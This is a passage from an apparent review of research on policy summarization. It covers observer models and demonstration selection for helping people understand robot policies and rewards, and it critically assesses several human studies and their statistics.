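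The skateboard game again stood out when Lee later analysed the results by game. In that game, counterfactual selection raised scores on hard questions from 27% to 49% and lowered scores on easy ones from 77% to 59%. Neither difference was significant in the other two games. The 22-point gain in this one game is enough to account for the whole average gain of 7 points on hard questions across the three games. The skateboard game requires more planning, because a person has to add the distance to the skateboard to the distance from there to the goal, and the totals for different routes can differ by a fraction of a point. The delivery robot can mostly deal with each patch of mud as it reaches it. Counterfactual selection may therefore help mainly where the trade-offs are subtle, but Lee looked at the games separately only after seeing strong differences between them in a later study.

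Lee also considers a simpler explanation, that people remembered the last demonstrations best and reproduced them. The later demonstrations contained what people needed for the hard questions, so recall could have raised scores on those questions without any better understanding of the agent's reward.

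## Observers who weigh several candidate policies

A first responder who is about to send out a rescue robot may have several theories about it. Perhaps it deals with the nearest emergency first, or perhaps it always starts with fires. She can hold such theories without thinking about the robot's reward, and she can check them against what the robot does. An observer model can represent this as a list of candidate policies, each with a probability that she revises after every demonstration. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, use Bayes' rule for the revision:

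$$b'(e) \propto \pi_e(a \mid s)\, b(e)$$

Here $b(e)$ is the observer's belief in candidate $e$ before the demonstration, and $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ is the probability that an agent following $e$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If an agent following $e$ would never take that action, the observer's belief in $e$ drops to zero.

Suppose a rescue robot has four tasks (a fire, some debris, a patient and a hospital) and always does them in the same order. There are 24 possible orders, and the observer considers them equally likely. If the fire is to the robot's left and everything else is to its right, one step left leaves the 6 orders that begin with the fire. If the debris is on the left too, the same step leaves the 12 orders that begin with either the fire or the debris.

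The agent doesn't have to behave optimally. A delivery robot might have a faulty rule that makes it avoid mud on its left but not on its right. No mud penalty explains this, so an observer who reasons exactly about rewards would rule out every possible weight. An observer who weighs candidate policies can include the faulty rule as one of them.

However, the observer can predict the robot's actions in unseen states only because her list of candidate policies is short. Qian and Unhelkar used 25 candidates in their version of the rescue task, which has 3,200 states and four actions and therefore allows more than $10^{1900}$ policies. If she considered all of those policies equally likely, seeing the robot's action in one state would not help her predict its action in any other.

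### AI Teacher

Qian and Unhelkar built the list of candidate policies for their system, AI Teacher, by shuffling the agent's reward weights among its features and computing the best policy for each arrangement. For a delivery robot with weights of −1 for steps, −3 for mud and 3.5 for recharging, shuffling gives six candidates, including one computed with −3 for steps and −1 for mud. Two others use a weight of 3.5 for steps, which gives the robot a reason to wander instead of delivering anything. But no candidate represents the fairly natural belief that mud is one and a half times as bad as a step. The observer model allows any policy, but every candidate built this way is optimal for some reward.

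To choose demonstrations, AI Teacher estimates the observer's knowledge as

$$\sum_e b(e)\,K_e, \qquad K_e = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[\pi_e(s)=\pi_R(s)]$$

where $\pi_R$ is the robot's real policy and $K_e$ is the share of states in which candidate $e$ predicts it correctly. This objective tolerates confusion between candidates that behave alike. If the observer is torn equally between the real policy and one that matches it in 96% of states, her estimated knowledge is already 98%, so the teacher has little reason to show her the remaining states.

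AI Teacher plans several demonstrations ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go and chess programs. The root of the tree is the observer's current belief, and each branch is a demonstration that leads to the belief she would hold after seeing it. The program repeatedly follows promising branches, adds a new one, simulates how the lesson might continue, and uses the result to update its estimate of every branch along that path. It can therefore choose a demonstration that teaches little by itself but prepares the observer for a more useful one. Each lesson in the experiments was a five-step trajectory.

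People can also choose states themselves by moving the robot and adding or removing objects in the interface, then ask what the robot would do. AI Teacher quizzes them about the first state of each lesson but doesn't use their answers to revise its estimate of what they believe.

### Chosen and self-requested demonstrations

In 2022, Qian and Unhelkar tested three ways of learning with 24 people from Rice University:

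- **Direct:** an algorithm chose all the demonstrations.
- **Custom:** the participant requested all of them.
- **Hybrid:** the participant decided how to divide the budget between AI Teacher's demonstrations and requests.

Each participant learned about three robots, using a different method for each, with a budget of 25 state-action pairs per robot. The first was the rescue robot, the second had to navigate a room with five doors and enter the nearest odd-numbered one, and the third sorted waste from a conveyor belt. After learning about each robot, participants predicted its action in 20 states, half random and half picked by the researchers, and ranked its objectives.

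Participants predicted 75% of the actions correctly on average. They scored higher with the hybrid method than with the direct one for all three robots, and about as well as with the custom method. For the recycling robot, for example, they averaged 90% with the hybrid method and 68% with the direct one. However, the choice of method had no significant overall effect on predictions ($p = 0.17$) or on the ranking of objectives ($p = 0.22$). It did affect how people rated the experience ($p = 0.049$).

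Only eight people used each method for each robot. For the recycling robot, a $t$-test on the reported averages and standard deviations gives $p \approx 0.02$, which rises to about 0.07 after correcting for three robots. The direct method also used the algorithm of Huang and colleagues instead of AI Teacher's own search. The hybrid and direct groups therefore differed both in who chose the demonstrations and in which algorithm was used, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to interactivity alone.

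The comparison with the custom method is less encouraging for observer models. People who requested every demonstration themselves did about as well as those who could also use demonstrations chosen by AI Teacher. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may identify gaps in their own knowledge more accurately than the model can. Even so, three quarters of the participants wanted both kinds of demonstration and control over the balance between them.

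### Finding out which candidate a person believes

AI Teacher has to assume what a person believes at the start. Two years later, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) added a way to estimate these initial beliefs. Their method, Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), alternates between short quizzes and demonstrations.

Each quiz asks what the robot will do in a few states. PPS assumes that the person picks one candidate $\pi_h$ at the start of the quiz, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and answers every question from that candidate. The aim is to find out which one she picked. PPS therefore asks about the state whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about $h$:

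$$s_q = \arg\min_{s} H(h \mid a_U; s)$$

where $a_U$ is her answer and $H$ is the conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that would remain on average after hearing it. With four equally likely candidates, the entropy starts at 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. If all four predict the same action in some state, asking about it leaves the full 2 bits. If they split evenly between two actions, 1 bit remains, and if they all predict different actions, her answer identifies the candidate. PPS chooses each later question in the quiz in the light of her previous answers.

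At the end of the quiz, PPS finds the candidate $z$ that best explains all the answers. It represents its uncertainty about her belief with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution's parameters are $\alpha_i = m\,b(\pi_i) + 1$, and PPS takes the most probable belief after counting $z$ as one new observation. The update simplifies to

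$$b_{\text{new}}(\pi_i) = \frac{m\,b(\pi_i) + \mathbb{1}[i=z]}{m+1}$$

Qian and colleagues set $m$ to 2, so the current estimate counts as much as two quizzes. With four equally likely candidates, one quiz raises the probability of the inferred candidate from 0.25 to $(0.5+1)/3 = 0.5$ and lowers that of each other candidate to $0.5/3$, or about 0.17. If the next two quizzes point to the same candidate, its probability rises to 0.67 and then 0.78.

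Because $m$ stays the same, the latest quiz always determines a third of the estimate. This is useful while someone is learning, since her older answers may no longer reflect what she thinks. But the estimate never settles for a person who is unsure. If she believes one candidate with probability 0.7 and her quizzes reflect this, the estimate will keep fluctuating around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. In simulations with four-question quizzes, the researchers considered the estimates acceptable after about three quizzes.

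### Choosing demonstrations for that belief

PPS then looks for the demonstrations that would most increase the person's belief in the robot's real policy. This is a stricter goal than AI Teacher's, because a candidate that matches the robot in 96% of states still counts as wrong. PPS replaces the tree search with greedy selection to save time.

Since the robot always takes the same action in a given state, a demonstration that the person fully understands would raise her belief in the real policy to

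$$\Pr(\pi_R \mid s,a) = \frac{b(\pi_R)}{\sum_i b(\pi_i)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the probability that she gave to the robot's action beforehand. The best next demonstration is therefore the one she least expects.

But people sometimes misunderstand what they see. PPS includes a comprehension probability $p_c$ and assumes that a demonstration leaves her belief unchanged when she fails to understand it:

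$$b(\pi_i \mid e) = p_c \Pr(\pi_i \mid e \text{ understood}) + (1-p_c)\,b(\pi_i)$$

In this formula, $e$ is the demonstration. Suppose that after the quiz, one wrong policy has a probability of 0.5 and the other three, one of which is correct, have 0.17 each. PPS then shows a demonstration that fits only the correct policy and one other policy at 0.17. With full comprehension, these two would rise to 0.5 each. If $p_c$ is 0.5, the correct policy rises only to 0.33, and the policy that started at 0.5 falls only to 0.25. Showing the same demonstration again would raise the correct policy to 0.42, so repetition helps, as it does for the observers who only down-weight unlikely rewards.

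The value of $p_c$ affects how soon PPS moves on to a different demonstration, but not which single demonstration looks best, because the term $(1-p_c)\,b(\pi_R)$ is the same for all of them. PPS starts with $p_c = 0.5$ and then sets it to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly so far. A low share can mean that the person doesn't take in demonstrations, or that she started out believing the wrong policy. Someone who firmly believes the wrong policy may answer only 2 questions out of 12 correctly before she has seen any demonstrations. PPS would then set $p_c$ to 1/6, as if she took in one demonstration in six, and might keep repeating an example that she understood the first time.

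### The PPS studies

In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues told 33 people online what the robot would do, rather than showing them, and checked whether PPS could identify the policy from their answers to three four-question quizzes. In the rescue task, for example, they told participants the order of the robot's tasks. PPS had 24 candidate policies for this robot, one for each order, and 32 for the navigation robot, one for each combination of doors it might use.

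| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers matching the described policy (out of 12) | 9.09 | 5.97 |
| People for whom PPS found the described policy | 12 | 2 |
| People for whom PPS found a very similar policy | 7 | 12 |
| People for whom PPS found neither | 14 | 19 |

The "very similar" policies take the same action as the described one in about 96% of states. We can't tell how many of the remaining cases are errors by PPS, because people may not have believed, remembered or understood the description. Qian and colleagues suggest that some participants needed guidance about individual actions. When the navigation robot has to both move forward and turn left, it always moves forward first. The description didn't mention this, and the candidate policies differ only in their doors. PPS therefore has to treat a wrong guess about turning as evidence about which doors the person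 has in mind.

The main study took place in person with 30 students, 15 of whom received personalised demonstrations. Everyone first saw the same six demonstrations of an old policy and took three quizzes. The researchers then said that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Participants saw three demonstrations of the new policy, took two more quizzes of three questions each, and saw another three demonstrations. The control group also answered quizzes, but the algorithm ignored their answers. The study therefore tested personalisation more cleanly than the 2022 study tested interactivity.

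At the end, participants predicted the robot's actions, chose their own actions as its teammate, and removed false objectives from a list before ranking the rest. On the questions about objectives, the PPS group scored 86% for the navigation robot and 88% for the rescue robot, compared with 71% and 77% in the control group. The PPS group also scored higher on questions about actions, but the researchers show these results only in a chart. They call the improvement on objectives significant but report no $p$-value or measure of spread, so it is hard to say how much of it could be due to chance.

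The exact averages (70.77%, 86.15%, 76.92% and 88.46%) are all fractions whose denominators are multiples of 13, which groups of 15 people would not normally produce. Perhaps the analysis left out two people from each group, or the questions had a maximum of 13 points.

Participants rated the importance of the demonstrations at 6.2 out of 7 and the quizzes at 5.3. Given the choice, 16 of the 30 would spend three quarters of their time on demonstrations and the rest on questions, and 8 would split it equally.

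### Beliefs that aren't on the list

These methods assume that the list contains both the robot's real policy and whatever the person wrongly believes. The designers know the real policy and can include it, but misconceptions are harder to anticipate. For example, Qian and Unhelkar suggest that a user might think the rescue robot does the closest task first, but the 24 candidates in PPS are all fixed orders, so none of them matches that belief.

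Suppose a person with this theory takes a quiz in which the patient is usually closest. She predicts that the robot will go to the patient, and PPS infers that she believes in an order that begins with the patient. To correct her, it looks for a state where the robot goes to the fire instead. If the fire happens to be closer in that state, the demonstration is exactly what she expected. PPS then treats her misconception as weakened, although the demonstration has given her more reason to believe her theory. If the hospital were usually closest in the quiz, her answers would point to a different order.

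PPS always chooses one of the candidates as $z$, even if none of them fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a similar problem for robots that learn from people. If the robot's set of hypotheses is wrong but still explains a person's behaviour fairly well, the robot can mistake the mismatch for slight noise.

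The researchers' robustness checks provide little evidence about this. For AI Teacher, Qian and Unhelkar report that simulated users still learned well when the user model was wrong, but leave the details to a supplement. For PPS, Qian and colleagues simulated people with six different starting beliefs. Some mostly believed the real policy, some a similar one and some a very different one, but all these policies were on the list. The simulated people also updated their beliefs with the same formula that PPS uses. Even in the main study, the software update gave participants a known misconception, the old policy. The researchers conclude that the list is not a strong assumption, although they acknowledge that it may fail in practice.

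There is also some relevant theory. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied a learner who weighs a finite list of rules for classifying examples. If the teacher's estimate of each starting probability is at most a fraction $\delta_1$ too low or $\delta_2$ too high, teaching that aims for an error of $\epsilon$ achieves at worst

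$$\epsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

If the estimates are within 20% of the truth, a target of 5% becomes 7.5%. But leaving a rule off the list amounts to estimating its probability as zero. Then $\delta_1$ is 1 and the bound is infinite, so nothing is guaranteed.

Devidze and colleagues also found that mistakes about the learner's learning rate are more dangerous than mistakes about her starting beliefs. The learning rate is how much one contrary example reduces her belief in a rule. For any mistake about this rate, however small, there are tasks where the learner ends up with an error of at least 50%. The comprehension probability $p_c$ in PPS acts much like the learning rate, since a candidate that contradicts a demonstration keeps a share $1-p_c$ of its probability. In Devidze and colleagues' experiments, teaching seemed to fail mainly because the teacher stopped at the wrong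 time, so they suggest measuring the learner's real progress. PPS partly does this with its quizzes, but only in terms of the candidates included in its model.

A physical robot can also surprise people in ways that no candidate policy covers. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) used AI Teacher with a robot that sorts blocks into two bins. The 32 candidates differed in which blocks the robot preferred and where it put them. All 24 participants could request demonstrations in a simulation, and one group could also experiment with the real robot. One person put a shoe on the table, but the candidates did not differ in how the robot's cameras would interpret an unfamiliar object.

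In ordinary situations, both groups predicted at least 97% of the robot's behaviour correctly. In unexpected ones, such as two objects in one place or a change in the lighting, the group with the real robot scored 81% and the other group 75% ($p = 0.20$). The researchers suggest that people may simply have guessed correctly that the robot would ignore objects it didn't know.

One remedy is to build the list of candidate policies from people's own ideas. In 2022, Qian and Unhelkar suggested surveying users, or having them steer the robot as they expect it to behave and learning a policy from those demonstrations. They used neither method in their experiments, because verbal theories are hard to translate into policies and learning from demonstrations can take a lot of data. Another remedy, used by Choudhury and colleagues and by Narayan, is a continuous range of reward weights. This covers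 every trade-off between the known features, including a mud penalty of one and a half steps. But it again assumes that the agent is optimal for some reward, which rules out the robot that avoids mud only on its left.

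## Updating the observer model from test answers

A summary chosen in advance depends on predicting what the observer will learn from each demonstration. If she learns less than predicted, later demonstrations can mislead her. Suppose the delivery robot makes its two-step detour around a mud tile and she doesn't see why. In the observer model, she now knows that the penalty for crossing mud is at least two steps, so the next demonstration shows the robot crossing a mud tile to save four steps. She expected it to drive straight on anyway, so the crossing strengthens her belief that mud is harmless, even though the model now has her estimate of the penalty at between two and four steps.

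A test question can reveal the mistake. The teacher asks her to draw the robot's route on a new map, and she sends it through mud that it could have avoided with two extra steps. That route is best only if mud costs 2 or less. Her answer therefore gives a half-space constraint, as a demonstration does, but this one describes her own belief. An exact observer model can't fit both her answer and the detour. In 2024, Lee and colleagues replaced the exact model with one that can, and used it to choose demonstrations while the person was still learning.

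### A particle filter for beliefs

The new model is a particle filter, a method that robots also use to estimate where they are. It represents what the person may believe by a cloud of points called particles. Each particle is one possible set of reward weights and carries a probability. Every demonstration and every wrong answer gives constraints, and the filter multiplies each particle's probability by a factor that depends on how well the particle fits them:

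$$p(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \cdot x \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, n \cdot x} & \text{if } n \cdot x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the particle, scaled to unit length, and $y$ is the constraint. The unit vector $n$ is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points towards the side that satisfies the constraint. Particles on that side keep their full probability. On the other side $n \cdot x$ is negative, and the factor shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundary. The number $\kappa$ sets how much a person learns from one constraint, and she learns nothing when $\kappa = 0$.

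Lee set $\kappa$ to 2 for everyone because it seemed to work well in practice. With this value, if someone starts with no idea of the weights, one constraint raises the probability that her belief satisfies it from 50% to 70%, and repeating the constraint raises it to 80%.

The table applies this to the mud example, leaving out the recharging feature. It shows how much of its original probability each belief keeps, before the filter rescales the total to 1.

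| Mud cost she may believe in | After the detour | After her wrong answer as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 (the true cost) | 100% | 75% |

The two pieces of evidence conflict, and the model's estimate ends up at a cost of around 2. The model still rates the true cost as more plausible than a cost of 1, and it would take three such wrong answers to reverse this. This is because the filter measures distance on the sphere, where all the costs above 2 lie fairly close together. The model therefore treats a person who makes one mistake about mud as slightly unsure of its cost, even if she has understood nothing.

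After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability, leaving the filter with little detail about the beliefs that matter. The filter then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their probabilities and moving each slightly at random. The new set can therefore include reward weights that weren't in the old one, whereas Huang and colleagues' observers only reweighted the same 1,000 candidates.

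The opposite problem arises when the particles have gathered in one place and the person then gives an answer that fits almost none of them. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot and it has no record of the move. Lee resets the filter by adding new particles drawn from the formula above. With $\kappa = 2$, about 70% of them land on the side that fits the person's answer.

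To choose a demonstration, the program applies Lee and colleagues' 2022 counterfactual method to 25 beliefs drawn from the filter. Similar beliefs usually lead to the same predicted route, so the program spreads out its selection by repeatedly adding the belief farthest from those already chosen. This makes it less likely to miss a small group of beliefs than if it sampled purely at random.

### One lesson about mud

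Teaching proceeds in lessons, which introduce the reward features in the same groups as the 2022 method.

The mud lesson starts with the two-step detour. On the next map, avoiding the two mud tiles takes four extra steps. Someone who has learned only that mud is bad may expect the robot to go around, but it drives through. It must cross just one of the tiles, since crossing both would lose 6 points and the detour loses only 4. The learner then takes a diagnostic test, drawing the robot's route on a map that looks unlike the first two and contains distracting clutter.

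If her route is right, she moves on to the next lesson. If it is wrong, she sees it beside the correct one, and the program works out which constraint separates the two, which may be one the lesson never set out to teach. The program then picks a remedial demonstration that conveys the missing constraint on an uncluttered map, using the updated filter to predict what she will expect there. A remedial test follows. If she fails that too, she gets no more demonstrations in this lesson, only further tests with feedback until she answers one correctly. Lee and colleagues base this on the testing effect, the finding that people learn more when they spend part of their study time being tested.

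### The 2024 study

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online to learn about the delivery robot and a harder game with a skateboard. One group saw only demonstrations, in a preset order. The partial-loop group also took the diagnostic tests and got feedback on their mistakes. The full-loop group received remedial demonstrations and tests as well. The researchers excluded two people from the full-loop group, one who never failed a diagnostic test and one who needed an unusually large number of interactions, leaving 68 in each group. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard game.

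Everyone then predicted the agent's route on six new maps per game. The table gives the average regret, or reward lost, per question.

| Game | Demonstrations only | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone ($p = 0.027$). The partial loop did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the gain came from the skateboard game, where the difference between the full loop and demonstrations alone was significant on its own ($p = 0.014$).

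These are small amounts of reward. On the normalised scale that Lee and colleagues use for the reward weights, each step reduces the reward by about 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.72 in the skateboard game. The full loop therefore saved about a quarter of a step per question in the first game and two fifths of a step in the second. The researchers found no significant differences when they counted answers as right or wrong. Regret is the finer measure and a reasonable choice, but correcting for having tried both measures would double the $p$-value to 0.054.

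People with the full loop did not feel that they understood the agent better ($p = 0.41$ across the three groups). In the skateboard game, those with the partial loop found learning more frustrating and confusing than those who only watched demonstrations. Several asked for more demonstrations, perhaps because they noticed gaps in their understanding during the tests and got no help filling them.

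### What the observer model contributed

Compared with a fixed summary, the full loop adds tests, feedback, extra time on whatever a person got wrong, and an observer model that takes account of their answers. We can't tell from the study how much each of these contributed.

The partial loop used demonstrations fixed in advance, so an updated model played no part in choosing them. Average regret still fell from 0.42 to 0.29, about 70% of the improvement achieved by the full loop, and in the delivery game the two loops did equally well. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the diagnostic tests in both loops asked people to draw routes, just as the final test did. The group that saw only demonstrations had no such practice.

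Lee also ran the full-loop group first, to find out how many interactions to give the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. People who signed up at another time may have differed in ability or motivation. Giving the groups the same median number of interactions does not make their teaching equal, because the full loop gives struggling learners more interactions and quick learners fewer, however good its observer model is.

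A better control group would go through the same loop, with the same tests and feedback. After a mistake, its members would also get a remedial demonstration, but the program would pick it at random from all those that convey the missed constraint, without using the filter. If the full loop still did better, the filter's predictions would explain the difference. To equalise the amount of teaching, each person in the control group could receive as many interactions as a partner in the full-loop group. The researchers would also have to assign people to the groups at random over the same period. The control group in the study of Personalized Policy Summarization came close to this design, because its members answered quizzes that the algorithm ignored. The fixed sequence in Narayan's thesis, which was planned with the particle filter and taught with the partial loop, doesn't show whether the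 filter's predictions help either.

The filter may also fail to track what people believe. At the end of each game, Lee asked participants to guess the reward weights. Even with the full loop, 28 of 68 people got the sign of at least one weight wrong for the delivery robot, for instance by treating a penalty as a reward, and 31 of 68 got at least one sign wrong in the skateboard game.

Knowing the weights may not be enough to work out the best route. In a follow-up study, 68 people saw no demonstrations but had the exact weights on screen throughout, including during the final test. Their average regret was 0.66, almost three times as high as with the full loop, and in the skateboard game it reached 1.07. The particle filter can't represent this kind of failure because it treats every wrong answer as a sign of a wrong belief about the reward. It may therefore pick a remedial demonstration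 to correct a belief that the person doesn't hold.

### Adaptive teaching of machine learners

If the learner is a program, a teacher can know exactly how it learns, and researchers can prove how much adapting to it helps. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that adjusts its reward weights a little after each demonstration. An all-knowing teacher can compute the effect of every possible demonstration and choose the one that moves the learner closest to the target weights. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap in reward between the learner's policy and the teacher's, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about as many extra demonstrations as reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001. This growth rate holds only if the available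 demonstrations can push the weights in nearly the right direction each time and the learner can represent the target policy.

The paper's second teacher doesn't know how the learner learns. It tests the learner at intervals and demonstrates the task with the largest difference in reward between the learner's behaviour and the teacher's. In a driving simulation, it taught much faster than a teacher that chose demonstrations at random, and nearly as fast as the all-knowing teacher. However, it relied on far more testing than a person would put up with. After every five demonstrations, the learner drove each of the simulation's 40 stretches of road five times, or 200 tests each time.

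This teacher failed when the learner could not represent the lesson. In one version of the simulation, the car earns a reward for using a reserved lane but gets a penalty if the police are there. A learner that only adds up separate features can't express this exception. The teacher kept demonstrating the same task because the learner kept failing it, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. Lee and colleagues' loop could get stuck similarly, since it repeats tests until the person gets one right. The participant they excluded for needing too many interactions had repeatedly failed similar remedial tests.

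*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) reports that human teachers adjusted their examples in response to learners' feedback, and that learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit their prior knowledge. A program that updates its observer model only after scheduled tests misses this kind of feedback.

### Teaching a group

A team that has to work with a robot may need to learn about it together. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, extended the particle filter to groups whose members all see the same demonstrations and take the same tests. The program keeps a filter for each person and can also keep one for the team, in either of two forms:

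- **Common belief** stands for what everyone believes. The filter applies the constraints from all the members' answers, so a particle keeps its full probability only if it fits every one of them.
- **Joint belief** stands for what at least one member believes. Each particle gets the factor from whichever member's answers fit it best.

Suppose one person's answer implies that the penalty for mud is at least 2 and another's implies that it is at most 2. The common belief concentrates around 2, while the joint belief still allows any penalty. A wider range of beliefs leads to more varied expectations, and demonstrations chosen for the joint belief narrowed down the weights the most.

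Jayaraman and colleagues compared choosing demonstrations for the team's common belief, its joint belief, the member who knew least and the member who knew most. They simulated 300 teams of three, made up of novices, proficient learners or a mixture, and included teams whose members learned one at a time. They based the learners' abilities on human data from an earlier study by Lee's group. After one demonstration, an average novice puts 70% of their probability on the side that fits the demonstration, and a proficient learner puts 81% there. Lee's setting of $\kappa = 2$ also gives 70%, so it models every learner as an average novice.

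Group teaching took 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback on average, compared with 17.1 when the members learned separately, and the teams reached about the same level of knowledge either way. If 17.1 is the total for all three people, each needed only about 5.7 rounds alone, so group teaching would save the teacher time but take more of each learner's time.

None of the four strategies was best overall. Novice teams learned more when the program focused on an individual, and proficient teams when it used a team belief. The differences were not significant for mixed teams. The simulated learners used almost the same particle filter as the program teaching them, so its model of them was probably more accurate than it would be for real people. They also never spoke to one another, whereas in a real team someone who understood the detour could explain it to the others.

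## How people's reasoning compares with the models

Every observer model includes an assumption about how people think, but most studies so far have tested that assumption indirectly, by checking whether a summary chosen with the model raised people's scores. A summary can raise scores for other reasons, or fail to raise them even if the model is right. Researchers can test the assumption more directly by comparing people's judgements with the model's predictions one at a time, or by asking people how they reached their answers. The results depend heavily on the task.

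### Inferring goals from a path

The main evidence that people infer goals from behaviour comes from cognitive science. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people work backwards from an action to the goal that would explain it, expecting others to plan fairly sensibly. Their model uses Bayes' rule to infer goals, and assumes a planner that usually takes the shortest path but sometimes makes mistakes.

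In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. In some versions the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves suited both goals equally well. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

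In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The third experiment comes closest to policy summarization. Its 23 participants saw up to four complete paths by the same agent, and after each one judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that uses only the last move. The table gives the correlations, which they corrected for overfitting.

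| Observer model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The models' predictions correlate highly with people's judgements in the first two experiments, but the last-move rule does almost as well, so these results only weakly favour them. The two kinds of model agree on most paths and differ mainly where the wall has a gap. The third experiment is stronger evidence. In one condition, all the example paths crossed the same square because a wall was in the way. Someone who copied the route would expect the agent to cross that square again from the new starting point, but people tended to expect the direct route. They expected the agent to return to the square only when the wall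 didn't explain the detour.

No single version of the model fits all three experiments. The version that allows changing goals fits best in the first two but poorly in the third, where the version with a stop on the way fits best. The researchers also fitted each version's settings to the ratings, but someone designing a summary has to choose the version and its settings before seeing any ratings.

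The task's design also favoured the theory. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens and, in the first experiment, described each one as moving towards a goal. The paths stayed on screen, so nobody had to remember them. A goal in these mazes is a place, which is much easier to infer than a set of reward weights. People did not have to work out, for example, how many extra steps an alien would accept to avoid a mud tile.

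### People who match and people who look for goals

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online for their 2019 study and showed each person one summary of either the HIV treatment program or the gridworld agent. About half saw a summary made for the IL observer, who copies actions, and the rest saw one made for the IRL observer, who infers a reward.

For the HIV task, participants saw 12 bar charts of a patient's biomarkers, each labelled with the treatment the program chose. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. For the gridworld, participants saw the whole map with arrows on 24 of its 81 tiles. They had to pass a quiz on the instructions and practise on three questions before predicting the agent's action in nine new states. The summary stayed beside the questions throughout. Afterwards, they described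 how they had made their predictions.

The next table compares people's accuracy with the simulated observers' on the same nine questions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy in the HIV task and 20% in the gridworld.

| Environment | Summary made for | IL observer | IRL observer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | IL | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | IRL | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld | IL | 78% | 22% | 38% |
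| Gridworld | IRL | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of imitation, usually finding the chart that looked most like the new patient's. Only one person mentioned what a treatment was meant to achieve. People did better with the IL summary ($p < 0.001$), as we would expect of imitators. They gained 12 percentage points, or about one more correct answer out of nine, compared with three more for the simulated IL observer.

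In the gridworld, 27% of people described reasoning about the agent's goals and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. People were almost equally accurate with either summary. (The paper gives $p = 0.24$, but the test statistic it reports implies a two-sided $p$ of about 0.5 or more.) Accuracy differed much more between the 20 people who described reasoning about goals (66%) and the 11 who described imitation (27%).

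The imitators did no worse than the people who gave vague descriptions, who also scored about 27% if we work out their score from the overall average and the other two groups' scores. The 20 goal-seekers therefore stand out from everyone else, so their lead over the imitators may not show that reward inference works better than imitation in the gridworld. Perhaps some people noticed where the agent was heading, which raised their scores and gave them something clear to write down. Those who noticed nothing may have defaulted to the nearest arrow.

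The goal-seekers' comments also differ from the method of the simulated IRL observer, which estimates a weight for each of the five colours. Sixteen of the 20 mentioned blue squares, usually as the place the agent was trying to reach, and only one wrote about ranking the colours. They seem to have picked out a single goal and assumed the agent took the shortest path to it, much as people did in the mazes of Baker and colleagues. This may explain why the goal-seekers did equally well with either summary, while the simulated IRL observer's accuracy fell from 100% to 22% with the IL summary. Seeing the agent stop on a few blue squares may be enough to guess that it likes them.

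### How far the human study supports matching

The HIV result is still the most direct evidence that a summary should suit the observer's way of reasoning. But Lage and colleagues used only one summary per condition, so everyone with the IL summary saw the same 12 charts. If those charts were unusually helpful for the nine questions, their effect would look like an effect of the method. Showing each person a different summary from the same method would have avoided this.

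The researchers picked the questions, like the summaries, to show a clear effect of mismatch. With the IRL summary, the simulated IL observer loses 33 points on the nine HIV questions, compared with 13 over all unseen states. People's 12-point difference might therefore be smaller on a random set of questions.

The summaries also differed in layout, with the IL summary showing 12 separate patient states and the IRL summary grouping the charts into four runs of three consecutive steps. Runs give an imitator less variety, which is a real difference between the methods, but the grouping may also have changed how people read the charts. A fairer test would show both summaries as separate states, or both as runs.

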